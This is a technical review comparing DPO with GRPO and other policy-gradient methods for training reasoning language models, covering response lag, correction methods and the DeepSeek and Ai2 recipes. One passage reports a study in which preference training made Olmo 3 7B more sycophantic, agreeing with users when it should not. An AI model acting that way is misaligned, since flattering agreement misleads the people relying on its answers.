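Overlapping generation and training cut running time by 41% without reducing accuracy. Generation took 12.2 seconds per step and training 12.8, so alternating between them left each set of GPUs idle for about half the time. DPO's lead over RLOO on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is a little over one standard error, but DPO does run faster because it trains on two responses instead of four.

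Noukhovitch and colleagues did not run RLOO or PPO with old responses on this task, so their evidence that DPO tolerates lag better comes entirely from short summaries scored by a learned reward model.

### GRPO with a checker and old responses

In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) ran the experiment closest to DPO refreshed every 100 updates. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with eight responses per problem and refreshed the copy of the model that generated responses every 64 or 96 updates. The experiment compared GRPO with no correction for lag to GRPO with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its current probability to the one recorded during generation, capped at 2. The table gives percent accuracy after 100 updates for three orderings of the training data.

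| Training | Refresh every 64 updates | Refresh every 96 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | 74.3, 77.8, 77.7 | 11.4, 28.0, 9.9 |
| GRPO with truncated ratios | 76.3, 78.5, 80.8 | 76.4, 78.1, 78.5 |

Without the correction, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then collapsed in all three runs at the longer interval. The simple correction prevented the collapse. In one run at twice the learning rate, GRPO with truncated ratios did even better, reaching 83.7%.

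These runs lasted only 100 updates. At the longer interval, the starting model generated the responses for the first 96, so the policy trained on its newer mistakes only in the last four. Pan also has no run with fresh responses in this setup, so the table can't show how much the lag lowered accuracy.

Pan mainly discusses how easily such experiments go wrong. The uncorrected version was meant to be ordinary GRPO with clipping, but the software computed $\rho_t$ against the training copy's own probabilities at the start of each update instead of those of the older copy that wrote the responses. With one update per batch, every ratio was exactly 1, so clipping never took effect. In a second training program, a bug made the first 33 updates reuse the same batch, and truncated importance sampling fell to zero reward. After Pan fixed the bug, truncated importance sampling reached 67% to 68%.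 When policy gradients are reported to fail with old data, the cause may therefore be a software bug.

### Lags of 256 updates

Zheng and colleagues tested a much longer lag by storing each batch of responses and training on it 256 updates later. They made four updates per batch, so the lag ranged from 256 to 259 updates, compared with 0 to 3 in their "fresh" runs. They trained on a large set of mathematics problems with a checker, and limited responses to about 4,000 tokens for one model and 16,000 for the others.

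Their correction, M2PO, replaces the fixed clipping range with a limit on the batch average of $(\log \rho_t)^2$. It removes the tokens with the largest values until the average falls below 0.04. Like clipping, it removes only tokens that the update would push further from their old probability. A token with a moderately large ratio can therefore stay in the update if the rest of the batch is close to the old policy. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests, in percent.

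| Model | GRPO, lag 0–3 | GRPO, lag 256–259 | M2PO, lag 256–259 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

Lag lowered ordinary GRPO's scores by 2.6 to 10.6 points, and M2PO recovered nearly all of that or more. This doesn't show that old data are better than fresh data, because the results table leaves out the right baseline, M2PO with fresh responses. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, M2PO at the long lag clipped 0.02% of tokens, while GRPO with nearly fresh responses clipped 0.07%, so M2PO's advantage on that model may come partly from less clipping. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint on the same eight tests, so they don't reflect any late decline.

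Other corrections did worse at this lag. GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole response, remained stable but lost about as much accuracy as GRPO on most models. Most of the four other methods tried on the Llama model broke down early. One of them was CISPO, which caps ratios much as Pan's correction does.

M2PO has not matched fresh GRPO in every test. *GAC* (2026) tested it at a staleness of only 16 and found it 4 to 5 points below fresh GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GAC's own method, which controls how closely successive gradients align, scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for fresh GRPO. Plain GRPO collapsed at a staleness of 32, although it had trained without collapsing at 256 in Zheng and colleagues' runs. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that similarly short lags reduced accuracy. On Qwen3-8B-Base, going from four to 16 updates per round of sampling lowered the average accuracy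 of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, with or without the paper's proposed correction.

### Lag multiplied by learning rate

One reason for these disagreements is that some updates change the policy more than others, so a policy that takes small steps may change less in 100 updates than another does in ten. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the refresh interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$ while training Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH. They used plain GRPO with a checker and no extra correction. The table shows the number of updates before training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

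| Refresh interval | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Doubling the refresh interval therefore required halving the learning rate to keep training stable. When a run did collapse, the timing depended only on the learning rate, not on the refresh interval. Some of these runs improved before they collapsed, so an unstable setting could look good in a short experiment.

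With $\eta$ between $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $8 \times 10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 1,400 updates at an interval of 32. If the rule held at longer intervals, refreshing the responses every 100 updates would need a learning rate of about $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the model would learn little from each update.

The threshold varies widely. Pan's uncorrected runs with an interval of 64 had $S\eta = 1.3 \times 10^{-4}$, 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, yet they lasted 100 updates without collapsing. One of them, continued to 300 updates, peaked at 82.2% and ended at 72.3%. Song and colleagues also used verl, the software in which Pan found clipping inactive, so the same setting might have contributed to their early collapses. The relationship between interval and learning rate is more useful for comparing studies than the exact threshold.

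### A loss between DPO and a policy gradient

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoided importance ratios by returning to the equation behind DPO. Their method, OAPL, maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the generating copy. For the best policy $\pi^*$, every response satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

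DPO cancels $V^*$ by comparing two responses. OAPL instead estimates it from a group of responses and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Since the equation holds for each response separately, OAPL doesn't need to reweight old responses.

Suppose two of eight responses are right and $\beta = 1$. Then $V^* = \log(0.75 + 0.25e) = 0.36$. OAPL's loss is lowest when each right response is $e^{0.64} = 1.9$ times as probable as it was under the generating copy, and each wrong one is 0.7 times as probable. DPO on checked pairs has no such target. Right after a refresh, when the two copies are equal, OAPL's gradient is a policy gradient with $V^*$ as its baseline.

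Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. For OAPL, they updated the copy of the model that generates responses only every 50 training updates. For GRPO, they used importance sampling and responses at most one update old. Averaged over three training runs of each method, OAPL's peak accuracy was higher on all three sets of competition problems, and only GRPO's entropy collapsed. OAPL also learned steadily when the copy was refreshed every 100 updates. Lag should be more harmful with responses this long, so the result is stronger evidence about lag in reasoning models than Meta's DPO runs, which stopped at 2,048 tokens.

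Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with only two rounds of sampling, making about 400 updates in the first. The model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which another group had trained from the same base model with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000. Some of this difference may come from choices other than the loss, because Ritter and colleagues removed problems that the starting model never solved. They also reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%.

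*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) applied a similar idea to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps. Its weights compare the generating policy with a fixed target rather than with the policy being trained. Training stayed stable over 24 updates on the same responses.

### How much lag is useful

A long lag is worth having only if it saves time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) varied the maximum lag while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checked answers, and found that eight updates worked best. In their system, the generating machines receive new weights after every update, even in the middle of a response, and the trainer waits if it gets too far ahead. This system reached a similar final accuracy with less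 compute than generating a large batch and then making several updates on it, because the machines spent less time idle.

They trained the model with this lag and CISPO's capped ratios for 7,400 updates and 100,000 GPU-hours, and training did not collapse. But CISPO failed at a lag of 256 in Zheng and colleagues' test, so a correction that works at short lags may not work at longer ones.

Khatri and colleagues also found that ratios can be wrong even without lag, because generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated accuracy limit from 52% to 61%. The DPO loss doesn't use the probabilities recorded during generation, so it avoids this source of error.

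*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* tests GRPO at much longer lags, with a wider clipping range and no training on the unstable parts of wrong responses. This version matched or exceeded standard GRPO on five models in about half the time. The time saving came from switching less often between generating and training.

### The lags in one unit

Refreshing the responses every $s$ updates gives an average lag of $(s-1)/2$ updates. DPO at $s = 100$ therefore trained on responses that were 49.5 updates old on average, about a fifth of the constant lag in Zheng and colleagues' runs. The table compares results from training with checkers.

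| Training | Model size | Lag in updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Meta | 8B | 0–99 | Level with fresh DPO and GRPO |
| Online DPO, Noukhovitch and colleagues | 1B | 1 | Level with fresh DPO |
| GRPO with CISPO's loss, Khatri and colleagues | 8B | Up to 8 | Stable for 7,400 updates |
| GRPO without correction, Pan | 1.5B | 0–95 | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated ratios, Pan | 1.5B | 0–95 | Stable for 100 updates |
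| GRPO, Zheng and colleagues | 1.7B–32B | 256–259 | 2.6 to 10.6 points below fresh GRPO |
| M2PO, Zheng and colleagues | 1.7B–32B | 256–259 | From 0.5 points below fresh GRPO to 3.6 above |
| OAPL on mathematics, Ritter and colleagues | 4B | 0–49 | Above GRPO with a lag of at most 1 |
| OAPL on code, Ritter and colleagues | 14B | Up to about 400 | Level with DeepCoder |

The claim from 2024 still holds for plain GRPO, which lost accuracy or collapsed at lags that DPO tolerated. It doesn't hold for policy gradients in general, because several corrected versions have worked at lags as long as those DPO tolerated, or longer. No experiment has compared lagged DPO with corrected GRPO on the same problems with the same checker, so it isn't known which would lose less accuracy.

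DPO's remaining advantage is simplicity, since a developer doesn't have to record token probabilities during generation, choose a correction or check that the software applies it. This matters most when responses take a long time to produce, as with Zheng and colleagues' example of programming agents that can need more than 100 minutes for one round of attempts. For ordinary mathematics problems, a lag of about eight updates already removes much of the idle time, and policy gradients can handle that lag without losing accuracy.

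## Why developers of reasoning models moved to GRPO-style training

DPO can train on old responses and needs no probability ratios. Yet most developers who have published recipes for reasoning models train on checked answers with GRPO or a close variant. In their reports, they explain why they preferred GRPO to PPO but say little about online DPO, so any explanation of why they didn't choose it is partly inference.

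The evidence comes mainly from open models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. By 2026, models such as ChatGPT and Claude were going through many rounds of training, some of which may well have used DPO.

### DeepSeek's path to R1

*DeepSeekMath* analysed DPO as a method that learns from responses the starting model wrote, but reported no score for it. Its experiments compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rejection sampling did much better late in training when the responses came from the current policy instead of the starting model, and GRPO did better still. GRPO also used a different reward, the graded scores of a learned reward model, so its lead can't be attributed to the loss alone. DeepSeek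 therefore had evidence for training on fresh responses and for learning from wrong ones, both of which online DPO also does.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to the base model without any supervised fine-tuning. The reward was the checker's score plus a score for formatting the reasoning and answer correctly. Each of the 10,400 updates used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens until update 8,200 and 65,536 afterward. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

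R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, alternating supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. The table gives results after each stage, including the win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024, % | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1, supervised on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
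| R1, GRPO on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1, supervised on accepted responses and other data | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1, GRPO on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

The first GRPO stage added 15 points on AIME. The second stage, in which part of the reward came from learned models of helpfulness and safety, added less than two points on AIME but more than 25 on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs. DPO could have used such pairs directly, and DeepSeek's training software supported DPO, but DeepSeek used GRPO for preferences as well as for checked answers.

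### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving PPO

*DeepSeek-R1* justifies GRPO by comparing it with PPO, which needs a value model. According to the paper, this model takes up memory and has to predict from a partial response whether the final answer will be correct. That is difficult in long reasoning, because the model being trained may write a wrong step and correct it a thousand tokens later. PPO also usually subtracts a KL penalty at every token, so longer responses accumulate a larger penalty, which may discourage the model from reasoning at length.

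PPO is also sensitive to the setting $\lambda$, which controls how much a token's advantage depends on the final verdict and how much on the value model's predictions. The verdict's direct weight shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ with each token of distance, so 100 tokens before the end it is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of its full value at $\lambda = 0.95$, while at $\lambda = 1$ it does not shrink at all. When DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open software, and nearly as well as GRPO at $\lambda = 1$.

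DeepSeek's own test therefore supports the claim that GRPO needs fewer computing resources and is easier to tune than PPO, but gives little evidence that it is more accurate. The test also doesn't apply to DPO, which has no value model and no $\lambda$. Dropping the value model is the best-documented reason for adopting GRPO, but it can't explain why developers chose GRPO over online DPO.

DeepSeek also departed from standard GRPO in the first GRPO stage of R1 by setting the clipping constant $\varepsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. It found that tighter clipping discarded the gradients of too many tokens. With $\varepsilon = 10$, a token with a positive advantage contributes to the gradient until it is 11 times as probable as when the response was generated, and a token with a negative advantage always contributes. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16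 updates, so the responses were at most 15 updates old when used.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published unusually detailed training recipes, which show a gradual change. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 trained Llama 3.1 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO on checked answers. A language model judged responses to create the DPO pairs, which were meant to improve the model's answers in general.

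Ai2 also tried PPO on the preference data, with a learned reward model. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and scored slightly lower than DPO, which took about four hours on one. Ai2 chose DPO for the preference data because it needed less compute. Ai2 used PPO for the checked answers and did not report trying DPO on them.

The PPO stage used about 30,000 prompts, from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions that a program could check. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, after 65 hours on eight GPUs. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K. Ai2 used $\lambda = 0.95$, the value that did badly in DeepSeek's test, so better tuning might have produced larger gains.

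Ai2 switched to GRPO during its next project. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models with PPO and the later 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which removed the need for a reward model. Although a checker supplied the rewards, PPO had worked best in the Tülu 3 experiments when its value model started as a copy of a trained reward model. GRPO uses no value model, so Ai2 no longer had to train a value model or the reward model it was copied from.

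*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the three stages and uses GRPO for the last one, with several changes that other teams had published. Ai2 removed the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, discarded groups whose answers all received the same reward, and used truncated ratios to correct for differences between the generation and training software. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. "Think" models write long reasoning before answering and "Instruct" models do not.

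| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, 750 updates | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, 2,300 updates | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

GRPO added far more to the Instruct model, which started much lower, than to the Think models, which had already learned from other models' long reasoning during supervised training. Its effect also varied between tests. During the GRPO stage, the 7B Think model's score fell from 74.6% to 71.6% on AIME 2024 but rose on AIME 2025.

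### DPO as preparation for GRPO

The table can't show which method is more useful, because GRPO was always the second stage. Ai2 also trained the 7B Think model with each stage alone and measured its average score on ten tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction-following.

| Training of Olmo 3 Think 7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 72.7 |
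| Supervised, then 1,000 updates of GRPO | 71.9 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then 1,000 updates of GRPO | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, GRPO alone added 1.8, and both together added 4.0, so most of each gain remained when the two were combined. Ai2 evaluated each model once, so the 0.8-point difference between DPO and GRPO is too small to rank them.

The two stages also trained on different information. The chosen responses in the DPO pairs came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, with no check on individual answers. DPO was therefore a way to learn from a stronger model when direct imitation no longer worked. In an earlier version of the 7B model, supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, so the gain depended on the contrast with the rejected responses.

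DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. This makes it good preparation for GRPO, which can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes finds it. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO had made the majority answer over many attempts correct more often, but had not raised the chance that at least one attempt was right. Ai2's preference pairs came from other models, so the new solutions may be due more to those models than to the DPO loss.

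Training on such pairs can also make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a model goes along with a user when it shouldn't. For Olmo 3 7B, this rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after training on verifiable rewards. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model raised the rate more than training only on pairs that GPT had judged.

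Other developers have combined the methods in various orders. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with offline DPO followed by GRPO, and used GRPO for the reasoning stage of Qwen3. Meta used repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Llama 3, but for Llama 4 it put online reinforcement learning before a light DPO stage. Microsoft trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and Qihoo 360 trained Light-R1, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. These recipes mostly use DPO and policy gradients in successive stages, so they don't show how online DPO would have performed in place of GRPO.

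### Long responses and the cost of generation

The compute that DPO saves on updates matters less when responses are long, because generating them takes most of the training time. In Olmo 3's GRPO stage, responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a typical step took 1,000 seconds, of which the update took 125.

Online DPO would have saved very little, because it would have had to generate a similar number of responses to find its pairs. Even if it had trained on a quarter as many responses and cut the update to about 30 seconds, the step would still have taken 1,000 seconds, because the trainer was already waiting for the generating machines. Ai2 also could not easily have given the trainer fewer machines. For the 32B model, it used 20 machines for generation and eight for training, the fewest that could hold the model in its set-up.

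Offline DPO doesn't require generating new responses during training, which is why it remains attractive as a short stage. But the DPO runs that matched GRPO in Meta's experiment generated new responses at least once every 100 updates.

Better software has also reduced the time that semi-online DPO can save. Ai2 ran generation and training at the same time during GRPO to keep its machines busy. Its system starts a new response as soon as another finishes, because waiting for the longest one in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute. It also updates the weights on the generating machines mid-response, as Khatri and colleagues did.

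In a test on two machines, these changes and better use of the processors raised generation speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. Ai2 first trained Olmo 3 Think 7B in about 15 days, then repeated the run with the newer software in six days, with similar results. These savings don't mean that GRPO takes less compute than DPO in general, but they weaken the case for changing the loss to save time.

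### Rewards with several parts

GRPO accepts any number as a reward, so a developer can add scores together. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Suppose two correct responses to a problem have 100% and 60% of their words in the right language, and so do two wrong ones. With 1 point for correctness plus the language share, their total rewards are 2, 1.6, 1 and 0.6, with a mean of 1.3. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are +0.7, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.7. Correctness affects these advantages more than language does. DPO on a random pair of a correct and a wrong response would ignore language. Pairing the highest total with the lowest would take language into account, but the loss would not depend on how much correctness and language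 each contributed to the gap.

Olmo 3's GRPO stage mixed tasks that were scored in different ways. It used an answer matcher for mathematics, unit tests for code, programs that checked whether the model followed instructions, and a language model that graded chat responses between 0 and 1. When Ai2 trained only on instructions that programs could check, the model followed instructions better but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on the mixture preserved both instruction-following and the AlpacaEval score.

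This flexibility is a plausible reason to prefer GRPO, but neither DeepSeek nor Ai2 cites it as a reason to reject DPO. A DPO trainer could also mix tasks, as long as it formed pairs within each prompt. In the experiments on partial credit for code, GRPO benefited little or not at all from finer rewards.

The work of building pairs and refreshing a reference model is an even weaker explanation. Choosing a right and a wrong response takes little code or computing time. DeepSeek also refreshed a reference model, replacing it with the current policy every 400 updates so that the KL penalty would not hold back a long run. Ai2 dropped the penalty and so needed no reference. Standard DPO can't do without one because the reference is part of its loss, but in online DPO the copy of the model that generates responses can also serve as the reference, as it did in Meta's experiment.

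### Gains that continue over long runs

Developers who plan to use a lot of compute need a method that keeps improving the model as training continues, and GRPO has done so in published runs. R1-Zero was still improving after more than 8,000 updates, when raising the length limit brought a jump in accuracy. Olmo 3 Think 32B gained another 5.6 points on AIME 2025 between updates 750 and 2,300, and Ai2 stopped there only because it ran out of compute.

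DPO has no comparable record on long reasoning. In Pang and colleagues' four rounds on GSM8K, the last round added only half a point. Ai2 had to stop DPO early to get the best results, and it tuned the number of preference pairs. But Ai2's pairs were fixed in advance, so its results provide little evidence about DPO with newly generated responses.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) presented DPO-VP as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs less compute, but concluded that DPO lacks exploration and the potential for sustained improvement in large-scale, long-term training. Their model's accuracy had nearly levelled off after three of the six rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature in the later ones.

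Tu and colleagues did not test this conclusion against a long GRPO run. Responses from their model, DPO-VP, stayed about the same length throughout training, whereas R1-Zero's grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. But other groups trained the same base model with policy gradients and got responses of similar length to DPO-VP's, so the base model or the small budget may explain the difference. In Meta's experiment, policy entropy fell in the same way with online DPO and GRPO. Poor exploration may be a problem of iterative DPO with few rounds, or of any method that trains a small model on a few thousand problems.

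DeepSeek and Ai2 have not published a large-scale comparison of online DPO with GRPO. The closest is still Meta's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, in which responses were limited to 2,048 tokens and the two methods tied. A developer choosing a method for a run of several weeks could therefore point to similar GRPO runs that had succeeded, but would have had to take a risk on online DPO.

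### R1's example and the pull of habit

The scale of R1's success was persuasive, whatever its cause. Xiong and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that R1 had made GRPO one of the most widely used methods for mathematical reasoning, but that it was unclear whether GRPO was adopted for its inherent advantages or for continuity with DeepSeek's earlier work.

DeepSeek's list of contributions suggests that familiarity was one reason it used GRPO. The list credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and other members of the R1 team with refining the algorithm. DeepSeek therefore already had working code and people who knew GRPO well. The PPO comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* shows that GRPO also had practical advantages, which probably contributed to the choice.

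Early replications do not settle whether R1's success depended on GRPO, since PPO and even RAFT++ came close to GRPO on small models. These results suggest that much of the success came from a strong base model, a reliable checker and plenty of fresh responses. R1 was good evidence that a policy gradient could use all three, but it did not rule out that other losses could do the same.

Once many groups were using GRPO, they published improvements to it. Ai2's version took its treatment of unanimous groups, clipping limits and length normalisation from DAPO, and its advantage formula from Dr. GRPO. Ai2 also described removing the KL penalty as common practice. A developer who starts with GRPO today can use these fixes along with tested software and settings. Software libraries support DPO too, but there are far fewer published improvements of this kind for online DPO on checked answers. This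 is an inference from the recipes, since developers rarely write about methods they didn't try.

Ai2's *Olmo 3* gives another explanation: most developers of open reasoning models left out preference tuning, which includes DPO, because earlier work had treated it mainly as a way to match human values and preferences. Ai2 had to "rethink" it as a way to improve reasoning. On this account, many developers passed over DPO without having found that it performed badly.

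### Where DPO is still used

DPO remains a common middle stage in open recipes. *WildTrace* (October 2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model was trained on, used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as its three representative methods. It applied them in that order to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with one pass over the DPO pairs and 450 steps of GRPO.

DPO also suits tasks where a judge has to compare whole lines of reasoning. In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) used semi-online DPO to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, to check and correct its own work. They considered large-scale reinforcement learning too expensive for small models of this kind.

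Qian and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 worked examples of self-correction. At regular intervals, the current model then wrote several solutions to each question. A stronger teacher model ranked the solutions by the correctness of the answer, the logic of the argument and the quality of the self-checks, and the researchers built the DPO pairs from this ranking. Unlike Meta, they kept the fine-tuned model as a fixed reference throughout.

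The average score on six tests rose from 57.9% to 59.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 62.5% after DPO. More than half of the gain from DPO came from MMVet, where the score rose by 9.6 points. The score on AI2D, which tests diagram reading, fell by 2.4 points. Qian and colleagues report no GRPO run for comparison. They also used a teacher model to judge much more than the final answer, so a checker alone could not have produced the same preference pairs.
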